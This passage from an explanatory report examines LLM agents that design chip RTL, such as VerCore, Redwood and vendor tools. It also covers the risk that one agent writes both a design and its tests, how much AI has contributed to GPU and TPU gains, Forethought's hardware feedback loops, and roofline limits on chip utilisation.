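VerTQ has 5,129 floating-point units, and designing it took twelve times as many tokens as designing VerCore. Layout software fitted it onto a large FPGA at the requested 125 megahertz, but Verkor does not report running it on a board. The agent sometimes proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough, and it set itself clock targets that were too high.

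Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 today. Their published designs are too small to support this prediction. They say the first version of the agent fixed bugs and timing problems in a much more complex processor with 13 pipeline stages, but they give no measurements.

### Redwood and what "no human intervention" means

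Architect Labs, another startup, has an accelerator running on real hardware. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a specification, and the company's AI system then took less than two weeks to produce an accelerator for language models in robots and other small devices. The system wrote the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and kernels (the small programs that carry out the accelerator's operations).

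People could still influence the design a good deal with "no human intervention below the specification". The architects decided what the accelerator should do and, at least in outline, how it should do it. The two weeks are counted from when they finished the specification. They could also change it later, and the system needed less than 48 hours to take a changed specification through verification and back onto hardware. If the architects revised the specification after a disappointing result, they were steering the design, even if they never touched the RTL. That would be a sensible way to work, and the fast turnaround may be more useful to a customer than full autonomy.

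Redwood has running hardware but apparently no layout for manufacture, since the list of what the system produced does not include one. VerCore has a layout but has not been built in hardware. So neither project has completed every step from a specification to a chip.

Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Redwood runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 megahertz. Architect Labs compares it with a small Nvidia computer for robots. The company measured the Nvidia computer's performance and power, but projected Redwood's as if Samsung had made the chip on the same 8-nanometre process. On that basis, Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput and use about 47% less power, which Architect Labs gives as 3.4 times the performance per watt.

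The cycle count in such a projection is more reliable than the clock speed or power, because an FPGA can show how many clock cycles a program takes. The manufactured chip's clock speed and power have to come from a model, because an FPGA builds the same logic out of much larger and slower circuits. Memory is another source of error. If the clock becomes four times as fast and the memory stays the same, the arithmetic units wait for more cycles each time they fetch data, which slows text generation in particular.

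Buntz notes that Nvidia plans a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano Super for the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance. If Redwood were manufactured, it would probably have to compete with that successor.

Accounts also differ on which models Architect Labs ran. *Redwood* mentions Llama and Qwen models with several billion parameters. *EdgeALM* (2026), a paper on another accelerator for small devices, says Redwood's evaluation covered only text generated by a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Perhaps the larger models ran as demonstrations and only the small one was fully evaluated. The tenfold difference in size matters because small devices have little memory.

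Architect Labs has an obvious interest in the result, since it had raised $24 million two months earlier to make custom chips cheaper and faster to design, according to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026). In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Jon Peddie calls Redwood "a prototype and a projection", which seems right. Redwood is still the stronger of the two demonstrations because the AI-written RTL, firmware and kernels had to work together on a physical device, where a mistake in any of them would probably stop the language model from running properly.

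### What the EDA companies are selling

Most chip companies will probably get design agents from their existing suppliers. Cadence sells the ChipStack agent, Synopsys has AgentEngineer and Siemens has Fuse. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) compares them. All three connect a language model to the company's own simulators, provers and layout tools, whose checks determine whether a change passes.

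Cadence and Synopsys rate their agents' autonomy on scales from 1 to 5, like those for self-driving cars. In June 2026, Cadence announced that ChipStack had reached Level 5, which it defines as taking a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". Rob Knoth, a senior director at Cadence, then told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at "advanced Level 4". Synopsys claimed Level 4 in March and later Level 5 for its long-running agents, though it insists that human engineers "must always be in the loop". Siemens does not use numbers. Each company defines its own scale, so nobody can use the levels to compare products.

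The measured gains vary even more. These are some of the figures that Tom's Hardware collected.

| Whose figure | Claimed gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Time to validated RTL, against its own tools without agents |
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One round of RTL validation, from five weeks to under a day |
| Altera, a Cadence customer | About 10 times, "in some areas" | Verification effort |
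| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | From specification to verified RTL, against a team that needs four to six months |
| Synopsys | 25 to 40% | Debugging time, in early evaluations |
| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10 to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL |

The largest reported gains are for single loops in which an engineer used to read the results and decide what to run next. Large gains there are plausible because an agent can do this at any hour. But most customers care about getting from a specification to verified RTL, and for that Synopsys itself claims a twofold speedup. A team that needed four to six months would still need two or three.

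No independent group has checked any of these figures. AMD is the only company Synopsys named as an evaluator in July, and it has published an endorsement but no analysis. A fair test would give the same specification to two similar teams, one with agents and one without, and count the bugs left in each team's RTL at the end. Comparing speed alone isn't enough, because the faster team might have missed more bugs.

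Claimed gains are smaller in layout. Knoth said that some layout tools run for "days to weeks", so it may take a long time to test an agent's idea. Layout results are also rarely a plain pass or fail, because a change that improves speed may increase area or power use. And tuning programs such as Cerebrus had already automated part of the layout work.

Nvidia, a ChipStack customer, has also trained language models for chip design. To make ChipNeMo, it further trained general models on chip-design material, including its internal documents and code. Engineers could use ChipNeMo to answer questions, write scripts for EDA tools and summarise bug reports. As Hsu points out, this differs from Verkor's approach because it puts knowledge about chips into the model, whereas an agent like Design Conductor relies mainly on running the tools. The two approaches can be combined. *Large Language Models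 for AI Infrastructure* describes ACE-RTL, a system that pairs a model specialised in RTL with a general reasoning model.

### Who checks the tests?

Suppose a specification says that a counter should stop "after 16 packets", and the agent misreads this and writes RTL that lets a seventeenth packet through. If the agent also writes the test, the test will probably expect the seventeenth packet to get through as well. The design will then pass the test in a correctly working simulator, even though it doesn't meet the specification.

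Chip companies reduce this risk by having different people write the design and the tests. As a rough illustration, suppose a specification has 50 unclear sentences, any reader misreads each one 10% of the time, and there is only one way to misread it. Two independent readers would both misread a given sentence 1% of the time, so the chance that no shared mistake remains in the whole design is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If one agent writes both the RTL and the tests and reads each sentence the same way both times, the chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The true gap is smaller, because human engineers aren't fully independent of each other and an agent may notice an ambiguity on a second reading. But running more tests based on the same misreading would not close the gap, because they would all check for the wrong behaviour.

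For the same reason, *Faver* (2025) rejects the two obvious ways to automate the check, asking the language model whether the RTL is right or having it write a testbench in RTL. Instead, it has the model describe the intended behaviour in a higher-level language and compares that description with the RTL. Language models have seen far more ordinary code than RTL, so they should make fewer coding errors this way. A misreading of the specification could still appear in both versions.

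VerCore largely avoided the problem because other people had written Spike. Hsu's core also had to pass 40 standard RISC-V tests, but the rest of his check was weaker than it looks. He compared his first, simpler core with Spike by counting the instructions each executed. The counts differed by the same amount in every test, which does not prove that both ran the same instructions. The five-stage core then had to match that first core, which the same agent had written.

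A new kind of accelerator has no existing reference simulator like Spike. For VerTQ, the agent instead compared the hardware with a software version of the algorithm, but they rounded numbers differently, which caused small mismatches everywhere. The agent had to investigate each mismatch and decide whether it was harmless. Most were, but one exposed a real error in the circuit that computes exponentials. This check again relied on the language model's judgment, and wrongly dismissing a mismatch would hide a bug. Verkor also had too few servers for long simulations, so it tested the complete model on only 64 tokens of text, although it wanted to run samples as long as 32,000.

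Redwood's developers report that tests reached 95% coverage on every block. Coverage measures how much of a design, or of a list of planned cases, the tests exercised, not whether the expected results were right. The figure also depends on who drew up the list, because a case they didn't think of can't lower the percentage. The last few per cent tend to be the hardest to cover, as on conventional projects.

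Formal proof removes some of this doubt. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person working evenings and weekends directed a group of AI agents that designed a small network circuit and proved a theorem about it. A separate program checked every step of the proof, so it didn't matter that an AI had written it. After about five weeks, the design went to a factory on a manufacturing run whose cost was split among many small projects. Expert teams spent years on earlier systems with comparable proofs. The theorem dates from 1990, so the agents could not simply have picked one to suit their design. In most projects, someone still has to decide what to prove, and the proof doesn't help if they choose the wrong property.

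Even correct RTL can perform poorly in ways that a short test misses. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes how supervised agents at the University of Tokyo turned a basic RISC-V core into one that can start three instructions per cycle and run them out of order. The researchers set goals and proposed directions, and the agents wrote the RTL. At one stage, the agents added a better predictor of which way branches would go. The new version needed fewer cycles than the previous one over ten CoreMark iterations, but 10% more over 8,000 iterations.

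The slowdown began abruptly at iteration 238. The core has another predictor that decides when an instruction must wait before it reads from memory. One of its entries had reached the most cautious setting, so the instruction always waited, and there was never any evidence to change the setting back. An agent found the cause by examining the simulation iteration by iteration, and the fix was small. The agents knew about the problem only because they had run the core on an FPGA, which took 25 minutes including layout, compared with almost four hours for a full simulation.

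The finished core runs on the FPGA at 130 megahertz and scores 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz, 12% more than the best open core in the comparison. It also uses more than twice as much of the FPGA's logic, so the agents may have gained some of the speed by using more area. While working on the last three improvements, the agents made 29 versions of the RTL and ran 115 simulations, and the human supervisor sent 11 messages.

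A team that finds a bug in an FPGA design can load a corrected version the same day. On a manufactured chip, the same bug could mean months of delay and new masks. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a full set of masks for a 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million. Agents have made the RTL for a small processor almost free without lowering the cost of fixing a bug after manufacture. Companies will therefore probably trust agents first with FPGA designs and with blocks that can be checked against an independent reference like Spike.

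## Would progress in computing hardware slow without AI design tools?

Without AI design tools, progress in computing hardware would probably have been only a little slower so far. AI chips have improved enormously since 2012, but most of the improvement came from human ideas, such as calculating with shorter numbers, and much of it came before AI design tools were in general use. Faster design also shortens only part of a chip project, because manufacturing takes as long as before. The tools could become more important, since each new manufacturing process gives engineers more to deal with, and cheaper design would make more specialised chips worth building.

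### Three meanings of "depends on AI"

The easiest claim to establish is that companies use AI when they design chips. A company's own account is enough, and Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have all given one.

A stronger claim is that AI makes design faster. Testing it requires doing the same job to the same standard with and without AI. Companies have made such comparisons for single tasks. The Chinese EDA company Empyrean says an agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*. Engineers also sometimes use ordinary language to describe the metal networks that carry power across a chip. Markov told Tom's Hardware that AI has cut the time it takes to turn these descriptions into formal ones from a couple of days to a couple of hours, although people still need to check the output.

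The strongest claim is that hardware progress would stall, or at least slow noticeably, without AI. A test of this claim would start by comparing two whole projects, one with AI and one without, but the published accounts of AlphaChip, PrefixRL and Jalapeño contain no such comparison. Even a good comparison would not settle the matter, because companies that lost their AI tools would adapt, perhaps by hiring more engineers, reusing more old blocks or accepting a slightly larger chip. The evidence for the claim is therefore indirect. It is mainly evidence about where past gains came from and which steps of a project take the most time.

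The answer also depends on what counts as AI. Markov told Tom's Hardware that he counts all EDA software as AI, since its purpose has always been to take over human work. By that definition, progress clearly depends on AI, since nobody could draw a modern processor by hand. It is an open question whether progress would slow if engineers lost only the newer tools (learned tuning, learned placement and language-model agents). They would still have conventional synthesis, placement and routing.

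### A thousandfold in ten years

Bill Dally has twice broken down the growth in the peak performance of Nvidia's GPUs into factors. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers the ten years from the K20X, which could do about 4 trillion operations per second, to the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026) extends the period to twelve years to include the newer Blackwell generation. The factors in each column multiply to roughly the total.

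| Source of the gain | Ten years, to H100 | Twelve years, to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Dally did not give the second figure for instructions in the lecture; 13 is what the other factors leave over.

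Shorter numbers help because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Two 32-bit numbers need 1,024 combinations and two 16-bit numbers need 256, so halving the length saves about three-quarters of the energy. The K20X did its neural-network arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, and Blackwell can use 4-bit numbers.

Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more operations. On Dally's figures, which he scaled to a 45-nanometre process, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data. If the instruction does one multiplication and one addition, the arithmetic takes only 1.5 picojoules. In 2017, Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which amounts to 128 operations. Its arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30 picojoules. The total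 energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

The factor for skipping zeros applies only to neural networks prepared by setting two of every four weights to zero. The factor for two dies is even less of a technical advance, because the customer gets twice as much silicon. Dally admitted that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" there.

Smaller transistors contributed surprisingly little. The names of the manufacturing processes went from 28 nanometres to 4, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but Dally says the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. He credits the process with a threefold gain in performance per watt. Smaller transistors also make room for extra arithmetic units, so counting by area would give the process a larger share.

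AI design tools had almost nothing to do with the two largest factors. Nvidia's researchers developed the shorter number formats over years of published work. In one method, each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, which helps a 4-bit format come close to the accuracy of a 6-bit one. Dally also described several years of failed attempts to make hardware skip zeros efficiently before his team found a pattern regular enough to work. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) credits a research group of more than 300 people with helping to deliver the thousandfold gain.

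The timing also suggests that AI tools have not greatly accelerated hardware, because performance grew no faster in the years when Nvidia began to publicise them. Nvidia first publicised NVCell in 2021 and PrefixRL in 2022, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Performance rose 317-fold in the eight years to 2020, when the A100 came out, and about another 16-fold over the next four years, which is about twofold a year in both periods.

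Gains may have become harder to find after 2020, and AI tools could have helped Nvidia keep up a steady rate of improvement that would otherwise have dropped. One of the four doublings since 2020 also came from adding the second die. But hardware improved very quickly without these tools in the eight years before 2020.

### The same accounting for Google's TPU 8t

In April 2026, Google announced two chips, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a TPU 8t pod, a group of chips connected closely enough to work as one computer, has nearly three times the computing power of a pod of the previous generation, Ironwood.

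Most of that nearly threefold increase comes from using shorter numbers. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that each chip can do 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. A pod of 9,600 chips can therefore do 121 quintillion, which matches Vahdat's figure for the pod, so his figure counts 4-bit operations. The TPU 8t introduced 4-bit arithmetic in hardware, which doubled the throughput of its matrix units. The remaining factor of almost 1.5 comes from smaller transistors, extra arithmetic units, faster clocks and any increase in the number of chips per pod.

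Google also made several improvements that peak performance doesn't measure. Chips in a pod can exchange data twice as fast as before, and can read from storage ten times as fast. The TPU 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as its predecessor, so more of a language model's working data can stay next to the arithmetic units. Google claims up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar for the TPU 8t and up to twice the performance per watt for both chips.

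AI tools probably contributed to the factor of 1.5, but neither post mentions AlphaChip or AlphaEvolve. Instead of discussing AI's role in the design, Google emphasises that its chip designers worked with Google DeepMind, whose models the chips will run. For example, Vahdat writes that engineers sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to suit the data that reasoning models keep.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much AI could have added. If AI had shrunk the TPU's matrix units by 10%, as it did for Jalapeño, Google could have fitted in about 11% more of them. Without that help, a threefold gain in one generation would have been about 2.7-fold. The difference would matter to Google, which buys chips by the thousand, but progress would not have stalled.

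This accounting could still understate AI's contribution. Someone had to write the RTL for the 4-bit multipliers, test it and lay it out. If AI saved a lot of that work, it may have helped the new format arrive sooner, even though nobody would list AI as a source of the gain. Judging AI's contribution therefore means considering development time as well as performance.

### How much time can faster design save?

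Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If the part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take an illustrative chip project that lasts 24 months, nine of which are design work that AI can speed up. The other 15 cover everything else, such as planning, manufacturing and testing the finished chip. Then p is 9/24, or 0.375.

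| Design work | Whole project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 24 months | 1 |
| 4.5 months (twice as fast) | 19.5 months | 1.23 |
| 0.9 months (ten times as fast) | 15.9 months | 1.51 |
| None | 15 months | 1.6 |

Halving the design work saves four and a half months, and eliminating the rest would save only another four and a half. A vendor's claimed fortyfold speedup would therefore save the project little more time than a tenfold one. Empyrean's three-week saving would shorten a 24-month project by about 3%, and only if no other work could be done during those three weeks.

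The formula assumes that the other 15 months stay the same, which may be too pessimistic. If half of all projects need a second manufacturing run that takes four months, the average project loses two months. Better verification that halved this risk would save an average of one month, in a part of the project that faster design does not shorten. But agents that write RTL quickly and check it badly would make second runs more common.

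Shorter projects also don't necessarily lead to more frequent chip releases. Google sent the first three TPUs with AlphaChip layouts to the factory 13 months apart. That is less time than a typical chip project takes, so the projects presumably overlapped. A company that can afford several teams can release a chip every year even if each one takes three years. Faster design mostly lowers such a company's costs and lets it make decisions later. A startup with one team and one chip benefits more directly because its only product arrives earlier. This is one reason to expect that losing AI tools would hurt newcomers more than Nvidia or Google.

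### Are conventional tools running out?

The best argument that chip designers increasingly depend on AI tools comes from the foundry TSMC. Compared with its N5 family of processes, N3P has 2.3 times as many manufacturing rules for designers to follow, N2P has 3.1 times as many, and the forthcoming A14 has 3.6 times as many, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026). N2P also offers about five times as many standard cells as N5. TSMC says that conventional ways of optimising a design are approaching their limits as a result, while some of its customers want to cut their development time from 18 months to 12.

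Cutting the 18 months to 12 would be difficult because, by Amdahl's law, the steps that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. If manufacturing and testing still took six months, the other 12 months of work would have to go twice as fast.

TSMC has a package of instructions for AI agents that covers topics such as wire spacing, cell naming and the methods TSMC recommends for a process. Agents from Cadence or Synopsys can use these instructions when they run the layout tools. The package is at an early stage, and A14 is the first process it supports, so companies have designed chips for earlier processes without it.

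The number of rules has grown, but this does not necessarily mean a matching increase in work for people, because conventional software checks the rules automatically. A router that must satisfy 3.6 times as many rules may need more computing time rather than more engineers. The larger choice of cells is a better argument for learned tools, because a designer could miss good combinations that a program would find. TSMC also has a financial interest, because it earns more if customers move to its newest processes quickly.

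Without AI, companies could hire more people to do some of the extra work. Designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, according to the summary accompanying Dally's Singapore lecture. If losing AI tools added 10%, Nvidia would need another 300 person-years. It could probably pay for the extra staff, although experienced chip designers take years to train and many companies compete for them. A startup that needed 10% more money and people might never finish its chip.

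### What cheaper design could change

The comparison so far assumes that companies would build the same chips with and without AI. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who invented AlphaChip and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, think that cheaper design would change which chips exist. They make their case in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Their company plans to sell AI for the whole design process, so they have an obvious interest in the answer.

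They describe chip design as the bottleneck in computing power for AI. Asked to explain, Goldie said that neural networks existed for decades but became effective only with powerful chips, and that chips built around today's models would be more powerful still. This is a good argument that better chips matter, but it doesn't show that slow design is the bottleneck, since shortages of power and memory could also limit how much computing people get.

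Mirhoseini argues more specifically that AI methods change faster than anyone can design a chip for them, so chips and models can't be developed together. Google's experience supports her on the facts. Vahdat writes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google had to anticipate the demand for running models several years before its TPU 8i chip. Dally gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model used an unusual form of attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. A chip hardwired for the older form could not have supported the new one.

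Nvidia deals with this uncertainty by keeping its chips programmable, which makes them somewhat less efficient. Faster design would let a company commit to a particular kind of model later, so it could risk making a more specialised chip. In the 24-month example, halving the design work lets architects decide four and a half months later. Some uncertainty would remain even if design were instant, because the chip would still have to be manufactured and tested after the decision.

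Cheaper design would also reduce how much a company must spend on computing before a custom chip saves it money. Suppose a new chip costs $400 million to develop and would save its owner a quarter of what it spends on computing. The owner breaks even once it has spent $1.6 billion. If development cost $100 million, the owner would break even at $400 million, an amount many more companies spend. Goldie and Mirhoseini expect some of these companies to order chips without employing any designers, much as Nvidia sells chips without owning a factory. They mention hearing aids and augmented-reality glasses as products that need very low power or very fast responses.

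Dally and a student once built a chip for analysing DNA, and he thinks an engineer could write the code for its central calculation in an afternoon. The hard part was the rest of the chip, including the memory system and the on-chip network. Agents will have to handle those parts too before a company can order a chip as easily as it orders software. Dally's long-term idea is to keep those parts of a GPU and add small configurable areas where a compiler could build custom circuits for each program.

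Other researchers describe the present gains as narrower. Nikolić told Tom's Hardware that the industry seems to be using AI mainly to make existing work cheaper, while academics are more interested in finding new designs. Karandikar stresses that people still give the tools a lot of guidance, and Markov says AI helps a team do more work but doesn't make the team smaller. Markov is most optimistic about agents that supervise the design process, for instance by recognising early that a long layout run is going to fail.

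These views are compatible with a large effect later. Nikolić expects engineers to use the time they save to explore designs they would not have attempted before. If so, the number of chip designers might stay the same while the number and variety of chips grew. Losing AI tools would then do more damage than it would today, because companies would rely on projects that would be too expensive to design without them.

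### Machine learning in the factory

AI can also help with manufacturing, most clearly in lithography. A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern on a mask onto the silicon. The smallest details blur, so a mask with exactly the shapes the designers drew would print the wrong shapes. Engineers therefore distort the mask, for example by adding small extensions at corners, so that the blurred image comes out right.

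Software corrects for these distortions by simulating the light, comparing the predicted image with the intended one, and moving the edges of each shape. It repeats this many times for an enormous number of shapes. A neural network trained on earlier simulations can predict the printed image or propose a nearly finished mask, so the slow simulation runs fewer rounds. The physical simulation can still check the result. If factories had to give up the neural network, they could go back to simulating every round, but they would need more computers or more time.

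Machine learning can also sort pictures of defects and spot a machine that is drifting out of adjustment. This helps raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Raising the yield from 60% to 66% would give a factory 10% more working chips from the same wafers. Dally's breakdown doesn't include this gain, because it measures how fast one working chip is. Chipmakers treat their yields as trade secrets, so outsiders can't easily tell how much machine learning has raised them.

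Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that getting more chips from existing factories is especially valuable because new factories take years to build. An improved design for a lithography machine also can't help until someone has built and installed the machine. Better software can improve how a factory runs within months, but it can't remove these delays.

### When better chips help design better chips

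Nvidia trained PrefixRL on its own GPUs and then used the resulting circuits in new GPUs. In principle, AI could keep improving the chips it runs on, and each round could make the next one faster. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate how strong such a loop might become. Its model describes a future in which AI has taken over all the research and design that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines.

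Forethought separates this loop from two others, and gives rough estimates for each.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Factor of 10¹² |
| Better chip technology | Months to adapt factories, many months to make chips | 65% | Factor of 10⁶ |
| More chip factories | Years to build | 80% | Factor of 10⁵ |

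Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times that computing power per dollar doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the amount it does each month is proportional to the computing power available, and the first doubling of effort takes 12 months. If r is 2, computing power quadruples in that time. The next doubling of effort needs twice as much research but goes four times as fast, so it takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If r is 0.5, computing power rises only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling of effort takes 17 months. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

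Forethought estimates that r was historically about 5 for computer hardware. It expects a lower value in future because that estimate covers all research inputs, including physical ones that AI would not multiply, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. It still thinks r will probably stay above 1, which is the basis for the 65%. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe the analysis behind these odds as a "rough research note". The odds do not account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

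Manufacturing delays weaken the loop considerably. Suppose that in the example with r = 2, each round must wait another nine months for the factory to make enough new chips. The rounds then take 21, 15, 12 and 10.5 months, and no later round can take less than nine. Amdahl's law applies again, because research time can shrink to almost nothing while manufacturing time stays the same. A fourfold gain every nine months would still be extremely fast by today's standards, and Forethought expects that advanced AI would shorten the delays. AI should speed up progress in chip design sooner than in lithography, because a factory can often print a new design without changing its machines.

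Physical limits might end the loop early. Forethought thinks that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm. With a fourfold improvement per round, the loop in the example would reach that limit in its fourth round. A millionfold improvement would take a different kind of hardware that comes close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. Dally sees diminishing returns from new semiconductor processes. He thinks the easy steps are over, but he still expects several more doublings from better architecture and from using numbers with fewer bits.

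Sceptics can point out that a version of the loop has existed for decades, since chip-design software needs a lot of computing and better chips run it faster. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* lists this among the feedback loops that fade out instead of running away. It also describes a manufacturer that spends $5 million to make a $10-million-a-year process 3% more efficient. The improvement saves $300,000 a year and takes over 16 years to pay for itself, so it cannot finance a series of further improvements.

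The history of design software is good evidence about partial automation. Faster computers shortened the software's runs, but people still decided what to try next, and they did that no faster than before. If AI did three-quarters of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only four times as fast. Forethought's loop needs AI to do nearly all of the research, so this history can't rule out the loop.

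It is very uncertain how soon that might happen. A LessWrong discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises an earlier model by Tom Davidson that counts chip design as part of AI research. The model's median estimate is that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Forethought expects advances in chip technology to come after advances in software. Much of the knowledge about chip technology passes from one specialist to another and never reaches an AI company's training data, and many ideas have to be tested in physical experiments.

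## Why do programs reach only part of a chip's peak performance?

Dally's and Google's figures describe peak performance, the most operations per second that a chip could do if its arithmetic units were never idle. Real programs achieve only a share of this peak, called their utilisation, and published figures for AI chips range from 1.4% to about 90%. Much of the shortfall occurs because in some kinds of work the memory can't deliver data as fast as the chip could use them, however skilled the programmer. The rest occurs partly because new generations of chips need new programs, and even leading experts can take more than a year to write good ones.

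### What counts as full use

For training runs, researchers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per token for each weight (learned number) the model uses. A model that uses 10 billion weights therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token. A chip with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second could process at most 37,500 tokens a second. If it processes 7,500, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 20%.

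The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip can be busy moving data and still do little arithmetic. MFU covers only the time when a program is running, so it leaves out idle machines.

Utilisation also depends on which peak goes into the formula. Nvidia advertises 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 GB200 processors, but this assumes that the chips can skip half the work because of zeros in the data. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the peak is half as high without skipping. Dividing by this lower peak doubles the same program's utilisation. Developers who train with 4-bit numbers may still divide by the 16-bit peak. The result is useful for comparing the speed of training runs, but it doesn't measure how busy the 4-bit units are.

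### How memory limits speed

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. The roofline model turns this into an upper limit:

achievable speed = min(peak performance, memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches. On a graph, the limit on the program's performance rises in a straight line as this number grows, then levels off at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof.

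OpenAI's Jalapeño has a peak of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 15.4 trillion bytes per second, according to ServeTheHome. (Shan and colleagues point out that the peak is for the revised version of the chip.) Dividing the peak by the bandwidth shows that a program must do about 870 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

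A language model that writes an answer for one user does far fewer than the 870 operations per byte needed to reach the chip's peak. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the program does four operations per byte. This method can therefore reach at most 4/870, or 0.46%, of the peak, however well the program is written.

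Programs can get around the limit by doing more work each time the chip reads the weights. If 50 users are waiting for answers, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 50.

| Work on Jalapeño | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one token at a time | 4 | 0.46% |
| One user, eight tokens at a time | 32 | 3.7% |
| 50 users, one token each | 200 | 23% |
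| 218 users, one token each | 872 | 100% |
| Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 100% |

The second row represents speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking wrong guesses is wasted work, so the useful share is lower than 3.7%. The last row represents reading a prompt, where the model already has all the tokens and can process them together. This is why OpenAI describes reading a prompt as limited mainly by arithmetic, and writing the answer as limited more by memory bandwidth.

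The table overestimates how fully large groups of users keep the chip busy. The model stores data about each user's text so far, which the chip must fetch separately for each user. Many recent models are also divided into "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. If a model uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, each expert serves one-sixteenth of the users on average, so keeping the chip fully busy would take about 3,500 users instead of 218.

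Serving many users at once also makes each of them wait longer. On the DeepSeek R1 model, Jalapeño processed up to 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt, counting both prompts and answers. When every user had to receive 169 tokens per second, the figure fell to 12,258. A company may well accept this lower efficiency to give users faster answers.

Nvidia's chips have the same problem. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four language models on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. During the main matrix multiplications, the chip's activity counter showed 73 to 97% while most of the models processed new prompts, but 6.5 to 12.7% while they generated answers for one to eight users.

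Even the lower figures overstate the useful work. The H100's matrix units process blocks of at least 64 rows, and each user fills one row, so a single user fills 1.6% of a 64-row block. With 32 users, the counter showed about 72% for one model even though half of each block was empty. Siavashi and colleagues stress that this unused capacity is "not recoverable headroom". A programmer cannot make the blocks smaller, so the only way to use more of each block is to fill more rows.

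Other kinds of model can have low utilisation for similar reasons. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an MFU of 1.43% for a video recommendation system and describes such figures as common for models of this type. These models rely heavily on large tables of stored data and give the chip little matrix arithmetic to do. A low percentage is therefore not in itself evidence of bad programming.

The roofline is an upper limit, and real systems can fall well below it. If bandwidth were the only limit, a group of 128 Jalapeño chips could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user without speculative decoding, but OpenAI acknowledges that the real system is much slower. Cores also lose time when they start a new task, wait for one another or wait for the first data to arrive. Programmers can hide some of these delays by giving each core more work at once, but this is difficult when only a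 few users are waiting.

### From plain Python to tuned code

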